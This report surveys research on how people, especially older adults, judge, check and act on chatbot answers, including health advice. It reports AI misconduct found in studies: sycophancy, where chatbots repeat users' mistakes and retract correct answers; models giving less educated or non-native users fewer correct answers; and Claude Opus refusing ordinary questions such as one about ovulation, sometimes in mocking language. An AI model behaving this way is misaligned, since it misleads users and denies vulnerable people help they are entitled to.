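People show the same tendency with political headlines. In the American surveys, respondents rated false headlines about 14% more accurate when the headlines favoured their own party. Having seen a false headline before raised its perceived accuracy by about 4%, even in the oldest group.

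Chatbots can also adapt to the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) lists several forms of it from earlier research, including repeating a user's mistake and retracting a correct answer when the user questions it. Suppose a man asks why his new tablets are making him tired. A sycophantic chatbot may explain how the tablets cause tiredness even if something else is the cause. He will probably be convinced, because he already suspected the tablets. If the chatbot instead answers correctly and he objects, it may retract the answer, and he may take this as confirmation that he was right.

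### What ageing changes

Much of the research on age and false information concerns news, and it doesn't support the idea that older people believe more of it because their minds are failing. *Aging in an Era of Fake News* (Brashier and Schacter, 2020) reports that older adults more often forget where they learned something, but their sense of fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in, stays intact. They also have decades of knowledge to compare a claim against.

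Familiarity and forgetting the source can work together. For example, a 75-year-old woman reads in a chatbot's answer that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. A month later she remembers the claim but has forgotten that it came from a chatbot, a fact that might have made her doubt it. When she comes across the claim again, it feels familiar.

Knowledge can counteract fluency. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Competing cues*, gave participants statements that contradicted facts they already knew, and concluded that older adults relied on this knowledge even when a false statement felt fluent. The headline surveys are consistent with this. Repetition had its largest effect on people aged 60 and over, but they believed false headlines much less to begin with. Their rating rose from 1.83 out of 4 on first sight to 1.98 on the second, still below the 2.04 that people aged 18 to 29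 gave to false headlines they had never seen before.

Not every study finds that repetition affects older people more. In the first of two experiments in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, showing a fake headline three times instead of once raised its accuracy rating from 3.54 to 3.72 among younger adults and from 3.11 to 3.23 among older ones. The younger group again rated the fake headlines as more accurate overall. *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic* (Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared people aged 18 to 35 with people aged 61 to 87. In both groups, analytical reasoning predicted how well people detected false articles on subjects other than COVID.

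Knowledge protects people from believing wrong answers only on subjects they know. A retired electrician will probably notice a wrong answer about wiring, but may not know enough to notice one about phone settings or a new medicine. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject, so this protection may be weaker for chatbot answers than for news headlines.

People's existing beliefs can also mislead them. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* reports on how people judge whether the conclusion of a syllogism, a type of short argument, follows from its premises. People find this easier when logic and their own beliefs agree, and harder when the two conflict. Both effects were larger in older adults than in younger ones. Weaker working memory (the ability to hold information in mind during a task) and less enjoyment of effortful thinking explained part of the age difference when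 beliefs and logic conflicted. An older reader may therefore reject a false claim because it contradicts what they know, but accept a poor argument because they already believe its conclusion.

Brashier and Schacter also mention social changes in later life, such as greater trust in other people and more difficulty in detecting lies. These changes may not matter as much with chatbots. A chatbot's false statements come without the hesitation or nervousness that might give away a human liar, so younger users' skill at detecting lies would not help them much either.

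### An experiment on changing people's minds

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chatbot's arguments can sway people of different ages. They gave two moral dilemmas to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge.

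Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their view, read the argument aloud, and rated the action again. The researchers had prepared arguments for both sides.

| | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their view, switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Reversed their view, footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |
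| Positive trust in AI (5 to 35) | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Had used a large language model before | 84% | 12% |

The overall age difference in reversals was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older participants moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

The two age groups trusted AI about equally, and trust did not predict who changed their mind. How hard people had found the decision did predict this, and in the switch dilemma so did how unsure they had been of their first judgement. A survey that measured only trust would therefore have missed the larger shift among older people.

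Lack of confidence can't explain the age difference, because older participants were more confident in their first judgements than younger ones, which should have made them harder to persuade. Tamura and colleagues suggest that the explanation is cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to save mental effort. They found some support for this in the footbridge dilemma, where the older adults who changed their minds had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. But very few of the older participants had used a chatbot before, and it may have impressed them because it was new.

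The experiment also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, and no group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, so some of the reversals might have happened anyway. More importantly, the dilemmas have no right answer, and a person who changes their mind after a good argument may be thinking well. The results therefore show that older people can be more open to a chatbot's influence, but not that they accept more errors.

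### Whether confident prose reminds older people of trusted authorities

In a 2026 article in *The Gerontologist*, Choi, Rojas-Alvarez and Salinas argue that people aged 65 and over are at risk because a chatbot's confident, fluent delivery resembles the authoritative sources they learned to trust earlier in life. They call this risk "epistemic vulnerability", and their explanation doesn't depend on mental decline. It is plausible because, for much of the twentieth century, polished prose on a factual subject often came from an encyclopaedia, a newspaper or a public body, and an editor had usually reviewed it.

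Most surveys don't show that older people trust chatbots more than younger people do, though the argument might lead one to expect it. The U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation polled people aged 50 and over, and most had little faith in AI-generated health information. *Generative AI use before medical visits* reports on a survey that recruited people in Poland through social media. Among the 880 respondents who had used AI for health, average trust was 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. However, trust hardly varied with age in NORC's American poll, and people who answer a survey on social media may be unusual.

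Still, these surveys are not a fair test, because they ask what people think of AI in general, whereas Choi and colleagues describe how people react to a particular answer. Someone can distrust AI in general and still believe a clearly written answer about their blood pressure.

Cohn and colleagues came closer to this situation, because their participants rated the system after reading 20 of its answers. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted it least and rated the answers as less accurate than older groups did. This gives the argument some support, but the clearest difference was between the youngest group and the rest, and the oldest group began at 58, so it included many people under 65. The synthetic voice also influenced all ages similarly. A proper test would present the same wrong answers in polished and clumsy prose, and measure whether the polish raised belief more among people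 over 65 than among younger adults.

### Few studies compare age groups on wrong answers

Few experiments have shown chatbot errors to both younger and older people and compared how often each group accepted them. Denecke and Gabarron's study is one of the closest to such a comparison. The share of participants who judged a wrong reply accurate ranged from 11%, for a claim that heartburn is never dangerous, to 36%, for a reassurance about headache and disturbed vision. Age was not significantly associated with trust in the replies.

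This is weak evidence about older adults, however. The researchers aimed to recruit people between 18 and 65, and only 19 participants were 55 or over. Their analysis of age also combined right and wrong replies. They could easily have missed it if older people trusted everything a little less or were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

Experiments with other kinds of automated advice don't suggest that older people are generally more likely to follow it. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports that people were 0.36 percentage points less likely to follow an algorithm's advice with each additional year of age. If that rate were the same at all ages, a 70-year-old would be about 14 points less likely to follow it than a 30-year-old. But the advice did not come from a chatbot, and being less likely to follow advice helps only when the advice is wrong.

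Young, educated users accept chatbots' errors. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 40% for students whose version of the task made them reflect first. Current evidence doesn't show whether older people accept more or fewer errors than younger ones. Repeating the experiment with people in their seventies would show whether age makes a difference.

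### Whether some users get worse answers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked whether chatbots give some people more wrong answers than others. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3, all in use in 2024. Before each multiple-choice question, they added a short self-description by an imaginary user, and they compared the results with those for the question alone.

In the main experiment, the descriptions varied the user's education and command of English. One was by a brain scientist from Boston, and another was by Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and wrote in broken English. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models gave significantly fewer right answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers. Accuracy fell most for users who were both.

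Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users in 10.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the prompt did not describe the user. For example, it declined to say which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, a question it answered for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those given to less educated users.

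These descriptions mixed several things together, since Alexei differed from the scientist in far more than schooling. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the language and hobbies the same within each country and changed only the level of education. The shares of right answers on 1,000 school science questions were:

| User's self-description | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 89% |
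| American, more educated | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| American, less educated | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95% | 69% | 66% |

GPT-4 performed almost the same for all users. Claude Opus gave the less educated American slightly fewer right answers than the more educated one, and the less educated Iranian far fewer. Llama 3 did worse when given any description of the user, but better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Its results may be due more to a small model losing track of the question than to prejudice about the user.

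Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The training text may contain prejudices about people who speak English as a second language. In later rounds of training, people who know little about a subject may also reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to give such users the answers they expect.

The researchers acknowledge that the self-descriptions were caricatures, and people rarely describe themselves before asking a household question. But many chatbots now remember personal details from earlier conversations, and a person's spelling and grammar give clues about their education. The descriptions didn't vary age or digital literacy, so the study can't show whether chatbots give worse answers to older people or to people who struggle with computers. The developers have since replaced all three models, which differed so much in 2024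 that current chatbots may not behave like any one of them.

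## Who checks an answer, and whether checking helps

A convincing wrong answer does little harm if the reader checks it before acting, and most people say they check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 86 who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and only 14 said they always did. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked American adults an open-ended question, and 75% of the 890 who gave a usable reply said they checked at least sometimes.

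Someone who checked one answer last month can truthfully say "sometimes", so these figures are little guide to any particular decision. Yun and Bickmore (2025) found much less checking of health information. Of the 297 online workers they surveyed, 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 (about 19%) had cross-checked it, though with so few users the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. Thirty (about 48%) had followed the advice, so at least 18 people followed advice they had not cross-checked. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

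### What people opened when half the answers were wrong

Yazan and colleagues used their browser extension to log whether people checked a chatbot's answers, rather than asking them. Their 199 participants, aged 19 to 78, answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer beside each one. The participants didn't know that the researchers had made three of the chatbot's answers wrong. They could click a button to open Google results for the question, and could also use any other website or chatbot.

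82 people looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked it.

Asked afterwards how they had decided, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. The log doesn't support this, because they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. People opened ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they also rejected more of its answers to such questions, including right ones.

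The share who checked every time is probably higher than it would be in everyday life. A search was one click away, and participants knew the extension was recording the pages they visited. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Trust, chatbot literacy and a warm tone

The researchers then estimated how each characteristic related to checking and to the final answers. In this table, "no clear effect" means the result was not statistically significant.

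| | Opening ordinary websites | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Agreement with its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trust in chatbots | Less | Higher | Lower | More |
| Higher chatbot literacy | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher | No clear effect |
| Warm tone | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | More |
| Opening more AI sources | – | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
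| Opening more ordinary websites | – | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People with high trust also opened fewer other AI tools but were more likely to message the chatbot in the experiment, so they were asking the system that had made the mistake to confirm its answer. Over all six questions, trust neither helped nor harmed accuracy, because its two effects cancelled out when the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, trusting people would probably get more answers right overall than less trusting people, but would still accept more of the wrong ones.

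People who rated their own chatbot literacy highly checked answers no more than others, but they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging what they found when they checked. They didn't clearly agree less with the chatbot's wrong answers, so part of their advantage may have come from choosing better among the other three options after rejecting the chatbot's.

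The warm chatbot began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's, although only seven mentioned its tone afterwards. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

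### Why a second chatbot seemed to help and a web search did not

Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted more AI sources gave more right answers overall, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. They therefore suggest checking a chatbot's answer with another AI tool.

The study's data leave open whether consulting more chatbots caused the advantage. People who generally used more AI sources did better, but the same person did no better on questions where they opened more of them than usual. People who consult several chatbots may also differ from others in effort or general knowledge, for example. When the first chatbot was wrong, which is when a check matters most, the benefit was not statistically significant.

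The choice of questions partly explains why web searches didn't help. The researchers picked questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001. But a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites say elephants were first. Anyone who searched for confirmation of "elephants" could easily find it, and participants often treated one agreeing source as enough.

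Searching may work better where reliable pages agree. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in which web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy. But people who had the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

A second chatbot is a good check only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company matched more often. So did pairs of highly accurate models, even from different companies, so better chatbots may be less useful for checking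 each other.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and a second chatbot also gets 5 of those 10 wrong. If two chatbots that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time, the second would repeat the error on 3 questions, give a different wrong answer on 2 and give the right answer on 5. Differing answers would warn the user about 7 of the 10 errors, while matching answers would falsely reassure them about the other 3.

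Models can agree even more closely in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote often missed it.

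Disagreement between chatbots is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is right. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, one user said Gemini had suggested a disease that ChatGPT never mentioned. Another had asked AI, searched Google and seen professionals, but was still confused about what was causing the symptoms.

Few people check a chatbot's answer against another chatbot's. This was one of the least common ways of checking in Warren and colleagues' survey, and about 59% of Yazan and colleagues' participants never opened another AI source.

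### Following up with a doctor

In KFF's March 2026 poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional.

Younger people were less likely to see a doctor after using AI for their physical health. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI this way, and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards. That is about 58% of users under 30, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Many of these younger users may have had no doctor to check with, since under-30s often turned to AI because they had no provider or appointment.

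A follow-up is not always a check on the chatbot's answer, because the patient may already have had an appointment or may never mention the chatbot. Someone who stays at home and doesn't follow up may have had only a cold. Yun and Bickmore asked people directly how they check health information from the internet. Health professionals were the preferred source, but only 40 of 132 people (30%) named them.

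### How older people check in practice

Interviews show in more detail what older people do with an answer. *Dialoguing with algorithms* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people aged 64 to 78 in a large city in eastern China. All had at least two chronic illnesses and had used AI for health information in the previous month. The researchers found them through a community health centre, so all had a doctor within reach.

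A 71-year-old man described the most thorough check. AI told him he could take a certain medicine, but he remembered his doctor warning him to be careful with it because of his weak kidneys. He read the instructions in the packet and asked the community doctor before taking the medicine.

Others judged answers by their own experience. A 72-year-old retired nurse could read laboratory results and felt able to tell roughly whether advice was sound. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), a study of AI literacy among older adults, one participant approved of a chatbot because it gave the answers they would have given a patient. Checking answers this way is fast, but it works only within the person's own field.

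Some older people checked only the answers that seemed risky. A 70-year-old woman in China trusted AI to explain what a medical test was for, but always asked a doctor about important questions. Many younger people do the same. 39% of Warren and colleagues' respondents said high stakes made them double-check. This saves effort, but it requires people to recognise risky questions. A question about breakfast can look harmless, for example, but grapefruit interacts with some heart medicines.

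A few people went from accepting everything AI told them to rejecting all of it. A 74-year-old man changed his dose of blood-pressure tablets on AI's advice without asking anyone, and felt dizzy. He then decided that all medical advice from AI was untrustworthy and stopped using it. Lin and colleagues noticed such swings mainly among people with low eHealth literacy, but they call the pattern tentative, and they based it on interviews rather than a literacy test. They also quote the same man elsewhere as still using AI for advice on diet, so his rejection may have been less complete than it sounds.

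Digital skill may not protect older people either. Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026) argue in *Empowerment or disempowerment?* that digitally skilled older adults consult AI more and therefore meet more of its errors, without necessarily being better at recognising them. This fits the finding that people with high chatbot literacy checked answers no more than others did, although in that experiment they coped better with wrong answers.

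### Relatives as checkers

Many of the people Lin and colleagues interviewed sent medical advice from AI to their adult children on the messaging app WeChat. If the children found that the advice conflicted with a doctor's earlier instructions, the parents dropped it without further thought.

A relative's check is only as reliable as the source they use. The doctor's instructions are independent of the chatbot, so comparing its answer with them can reveal an error. A daughter who asks another chatbot her father's question may get the same wrong answer, and he may believe it more because it now comes from her. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong answers the children caught or how many correct ones they rejected.

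Relatives also differ in how they help. A 68-year-old man said his son always takes the phone, does the search and tells him the result, so the father has to ask again next time. A 75-year-old man's daughter lets him use the phone himself and corrects his mistakes, and he can now do the basics alone. A 68-year-old woman practised in secret after her granddaughter lost patience with her.

The people who most need a relative's help may not have it. Five of the 16 lived alone. One of them, a 71-year-old woman whose children visit once a month, turned to AI because nobody at home could help her sort out her medicines. That also left her with nobody to check the chatbot's answers.

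### Where a check breaks down

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that most experiments measure only whether people relied on an answer. So when someone accepts a wrong answer, the experimenter can't tell whether the person never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

A complete check takes five steps: noticing a doubt, choosing a source, finding the relevant passage, comparing it with the answer, and deciding what to do. A person who managed each step 80% of the time would complete all five about a third of the time. Low digital literacy and poor sight make some of these steps much harder.

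Blanchard and colleagues write that readers may doubt an answer because something in it looks wrong, or because they know that a certain kind of content, such as figures or medical guidance, often contains errors. People who know little about AI must rely mostly on the first, and errors in fluent text are hard to notice. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and the researchers warn that this habit misses errors that are hard to detect.

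Zhang (2026), in *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, studied 101 older adults in China who watched health videos presented by doctors or by AI-generated figures. They generally felt confident that they could tell the two apart, but when the videos were realistic they had no stable criteria for doing so and relied on the platform's labels. People with poor sight may not see those labels. One 75-year-old man with glaucoma has AI read its answers aloud so he doesn't have to read small text, but he could miss a written warning or a link.

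*Digital Health Communication Engagement Experiences of Older Adults in Community Contexts*, a review of interview studies, reports that older adults tend to trust health professionals and official platforms, such as those endorsed by governments. But a doctor is often unavailable when a question comes up, and may not welcome it. When a 76-year-old man asked his community doctor about an examination that AI had recommended, the doctor replied, "Do you believe it or me?" The man didn't dare mention AI to the doctor again.

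The difficulty with checking an answer online is telling good sources from bad ones. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. A wrong tap can also lead people to stop checking altogether. The wife of a 78-year-old man accidentally opened an advertisement that filled the phone with unwanted software, and the couple deleted the AI app as a precaution.

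Finding the passage needed to check an answer can be hard for people who have trouble seeing or using the screen. A 69-year-old woman has to lean close even with reading glasses, and sometimes presses the wrong button and doesn't know how to go back. Speaking instead of typing can also cause errors. When the 76-year-old man asked in his local accent how to take aspirin, the AI recognized the word as "amoxicillin", an antibiotic. If he had missed the mistake, he would have been checking the wrong drug. Kelley and colleagues also cite a study of blind people who use generative AI in spreadsheets, which found that checking was more complex for them than for sighted users.

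People with good eyesight often skip this step too. Warren and colleagues' respondents named reviewing the chatbot's sources as one of their most common checks. But in Yazan and colleagues' log, only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited came from links the chatbot had supplied, perhaps because the search button was so convenient.

To check an answer against another text, the reader has to keep both in mind and see where they differ. A 71-year-old woman said that by the middle of a long answer she had forgotten the first half. Enlarging the text makes this harder because less of it fits on the screen. Unfamiliar medical words can hide a contradiction, and someone who can't read the original language has nothing to compare a translation with. *Sources and preferences for nutrition information among older adults* describes older people who mistrusted what they read about food but felt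 they lacked the skill to assess it.

A pharmacist can find the relevant information and compare it with the chatbot's answer while the caller is on the phone. This may be one reason older people so often check with a person.

Several of the people Lin and colleagues interviewed automatically dismissed AI's advice if it contradicted their doctor. This is usually the safer rule, but it means rejecting AI's advice even when it is right about something the doctor missed. Telling the chatbot about a doubt may not resolve it. When one participant in the AI literacy study told a chatbot that they were sceptical of it, it replied, "You're right to have that skepticism".

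A 64-year-old woman in the Chinese study learned from AI that two of her medicines might conflict, so she told her doctor, who could change the prescription.

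## Health questions, from describing symptoms to deciding what to do

The 64-year-old woman who learned that two of her medicines might conflict had a doctor to tell, but many people ask a chatbot about their health before speaking to anyone. They describe the problem, the chatbot answers, they interpret the answer, and they decide whether to act on it. A mistake at any of these four steps can lead to a wrong decision.

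### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people get from symptoms to a decision. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, and recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home and had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

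| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better on either measure than the control group, who chose their own sources. Bean and colleagues conclude on their project's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

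The models alone could name a relevant condition almost every time, but people using them scored about 60 percentage points lower, so they missed most of the benefit of this ability. People scored only about 12 points lower than the models on choosing what to do next, because the models were often wrong too. Even participants who described every case perfectly and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the wrong action more than 40% of the time.

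These results combine participants of all ages, so they don't show whether older people left out more details or followed poor advice more often. All three models date from 2024. Current ones would probably choose the right action more often when tested alone, but that wouldn't necessarily help the people using them. Neither the models' answers to medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures in Bean and colleagues' trial.

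### Describing the problem

"People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). About half of the mistakes in the trial seemed to happen because participants left out important information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the full scenario indicated gallstones.

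JUCM, an American journal of urgent care medicine, describes two participants who reported similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One got advice from a model to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. A single word, such as "suddenly" to describe how a headache developed, could change the answer completely. That word should affect the answer, since a severe headache that starts suddenly is a warning sign of such a bleed. But patients may not know that it matters, while a doctor would ask how the headache started.

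Participants in the trial had the details in writing. People who are really ill have to notice and remember them, perhaps while in pain. But people who are ill can also answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and they have more reason to take care.

Duke University School of Medicine reports that patients often ask chatbots questions that assume the wrong diagnosis or drug. A sycophantic answer builds on the error instead of correcting it.

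Spelling and tone can change a chatbot's medical advice too, although they carry little information about the illness. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered the style of more than 200 patient questions but kept the medical facts. Some questions came from Reddit, and others were about fictional cancer patients whose records GPT-4 had generated. The researchers added typos and extra spaces to imitate people with little technical skill or limited English, and used hesitant wording to imitate people with health anxiety. They then checked whether four models advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

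Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers counted only changes beyond those they saw when they repeated the original message. For advice on managing at home, the increases in percentage points were:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
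| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic or colloquial wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as lower-case letters did, but led to fewer wrong recommendations to stay at home. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that range covers changes in either direction. Those suggestions rose by about 5 points on average.

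A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten doctors. GPT-4o was right in 92% of the original cases, slightly more often than the doctors, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language became more dramatic. Even in cases where most doctors gave the same advice whatever the wording, the models' accuracy fell by between 1 and 14 points, while the doctors' hardly changed.

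This time the models tended to recommend too much care, and changes in wording often made that worse. Style therefore seems to make advice less stable without pushing it in one consistent direction. Both studies used computer programs to make the changes and didn't collect messages from people who struggle with computers. Neither study looked at age. Real messages from less technical users may also leave out facts, which could do more harm than any typing error.

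### How urgent the chatbot says the problem is

Triage means deciding how urgently a problem needs care. Under-triage means rating a problem as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. A chatbot can explain an illness well and still misjudge how urgent it is.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month with 60 case descriptions. Three doctors had placed each case on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers submitted each case in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and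 whether somebody had played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. This was 33 of 64 responses, which covered just two conditions. In 28 of the 33, the patient was a 36-year-old with worsening asthma, and in the other five a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The tool identified that the asthma attack was persisting despite four uses of an inhaler, but it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

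Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that much of this result comes from the test's format. Ramaswamy and colleagues had instructed the tool to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions, which is not how people normally use chatbots. The first version of the reply, from March 2026, covered five other models and 17 newly written cases. The models scored 70.1% when they received messages in a patient's style and answered freely, compared with 63.6% in the exam format. On the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

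A later version of the reply makes a weaker claim. For this version, the team gave the original 60 cases to six models in four formats:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

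Free answers to patient-style messages now did slightly worse than the exam format. But in the emergencies, every free answer scored as under-triage was only one level too low. The models typically told the patient to get help the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The scoring put this advice in the "24 to 48 hours" category. A doctor on the research team reviewed a sample of difficult cases, rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department at once.

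Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't rule out that it performs worse than the models they used. Their results still show that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in everyday use. The rate also depends on which emergencies are included. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no under-triage in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and combining both sets would reduce the rate to 17%. Chatbots seem to recognise textbook emergencies well, but give less consistent advice when a patient is getting worse and isn't yet in obvious danger.

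ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care for 65% of the problems that the doctors considered safe to monitor at home. This rose to 95% when the message included symptoms and medical history but no measurements or test results. Most people asking from home have no test results to add. An unnecessary appointment does less harm than a missed emergency, but a person who receives several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

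The tool's suicide warnings were inconsistent too. In one case, a banner pointing to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added measurements and test results.

The Star's *Don't believe everything chatbots tell you* (2026) reports on a BMJ Open study that tested five popular chatbots on medical questions with clear, evidence-based answers. The researchers rated half of the replies "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, a category that includes both incomplete and false answers.

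### Finding the instruction in the answer

An answer can contain the right facts and still leave people unsure what to do. In May 2026, Hua, Na and Ayubcha told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy" and asked what to do (*CARE-BENCH*, 2026). The answer began with advice to sit or lie down, sip water and not drive. It then listed more than ten warning signs that would require an ambulance, and common causes such as dehydration and low blood sugar. Questions about whether the user felt faint, had slurred speech or could walk steadily came only at the end.

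Hua and colleagues consider these questions the right next step, because "I feel dizzy" isn't enough to judge how urgent the problem is. None of the other advice is clearly wrong, but a dizzy person has to read through all of it to find the questions, and may stop after the advice to sip water. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial also often mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

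To measure the problem, Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from medical consultations and patients' questions. Each case presents the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, one of four actions is right: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages and used GPT-5.5 to classify the action each answer communicated.

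When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 19% of their answers. They more often recommended a non-urgent appointment, in about 35% of cases, without enough information to tell whether the patient needed one. They recognised urgent cases more reliably, recommending urgent care in 73% of them.

The researchers also tried adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. This raised the share of answers that asked for needed information to 33.5%, but it also made the models more likely to send people to a doctor when self-care was enough. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of urgent cases instead of 16%, but its unnecessary recommendations of professional care rose from 43% to 57%.

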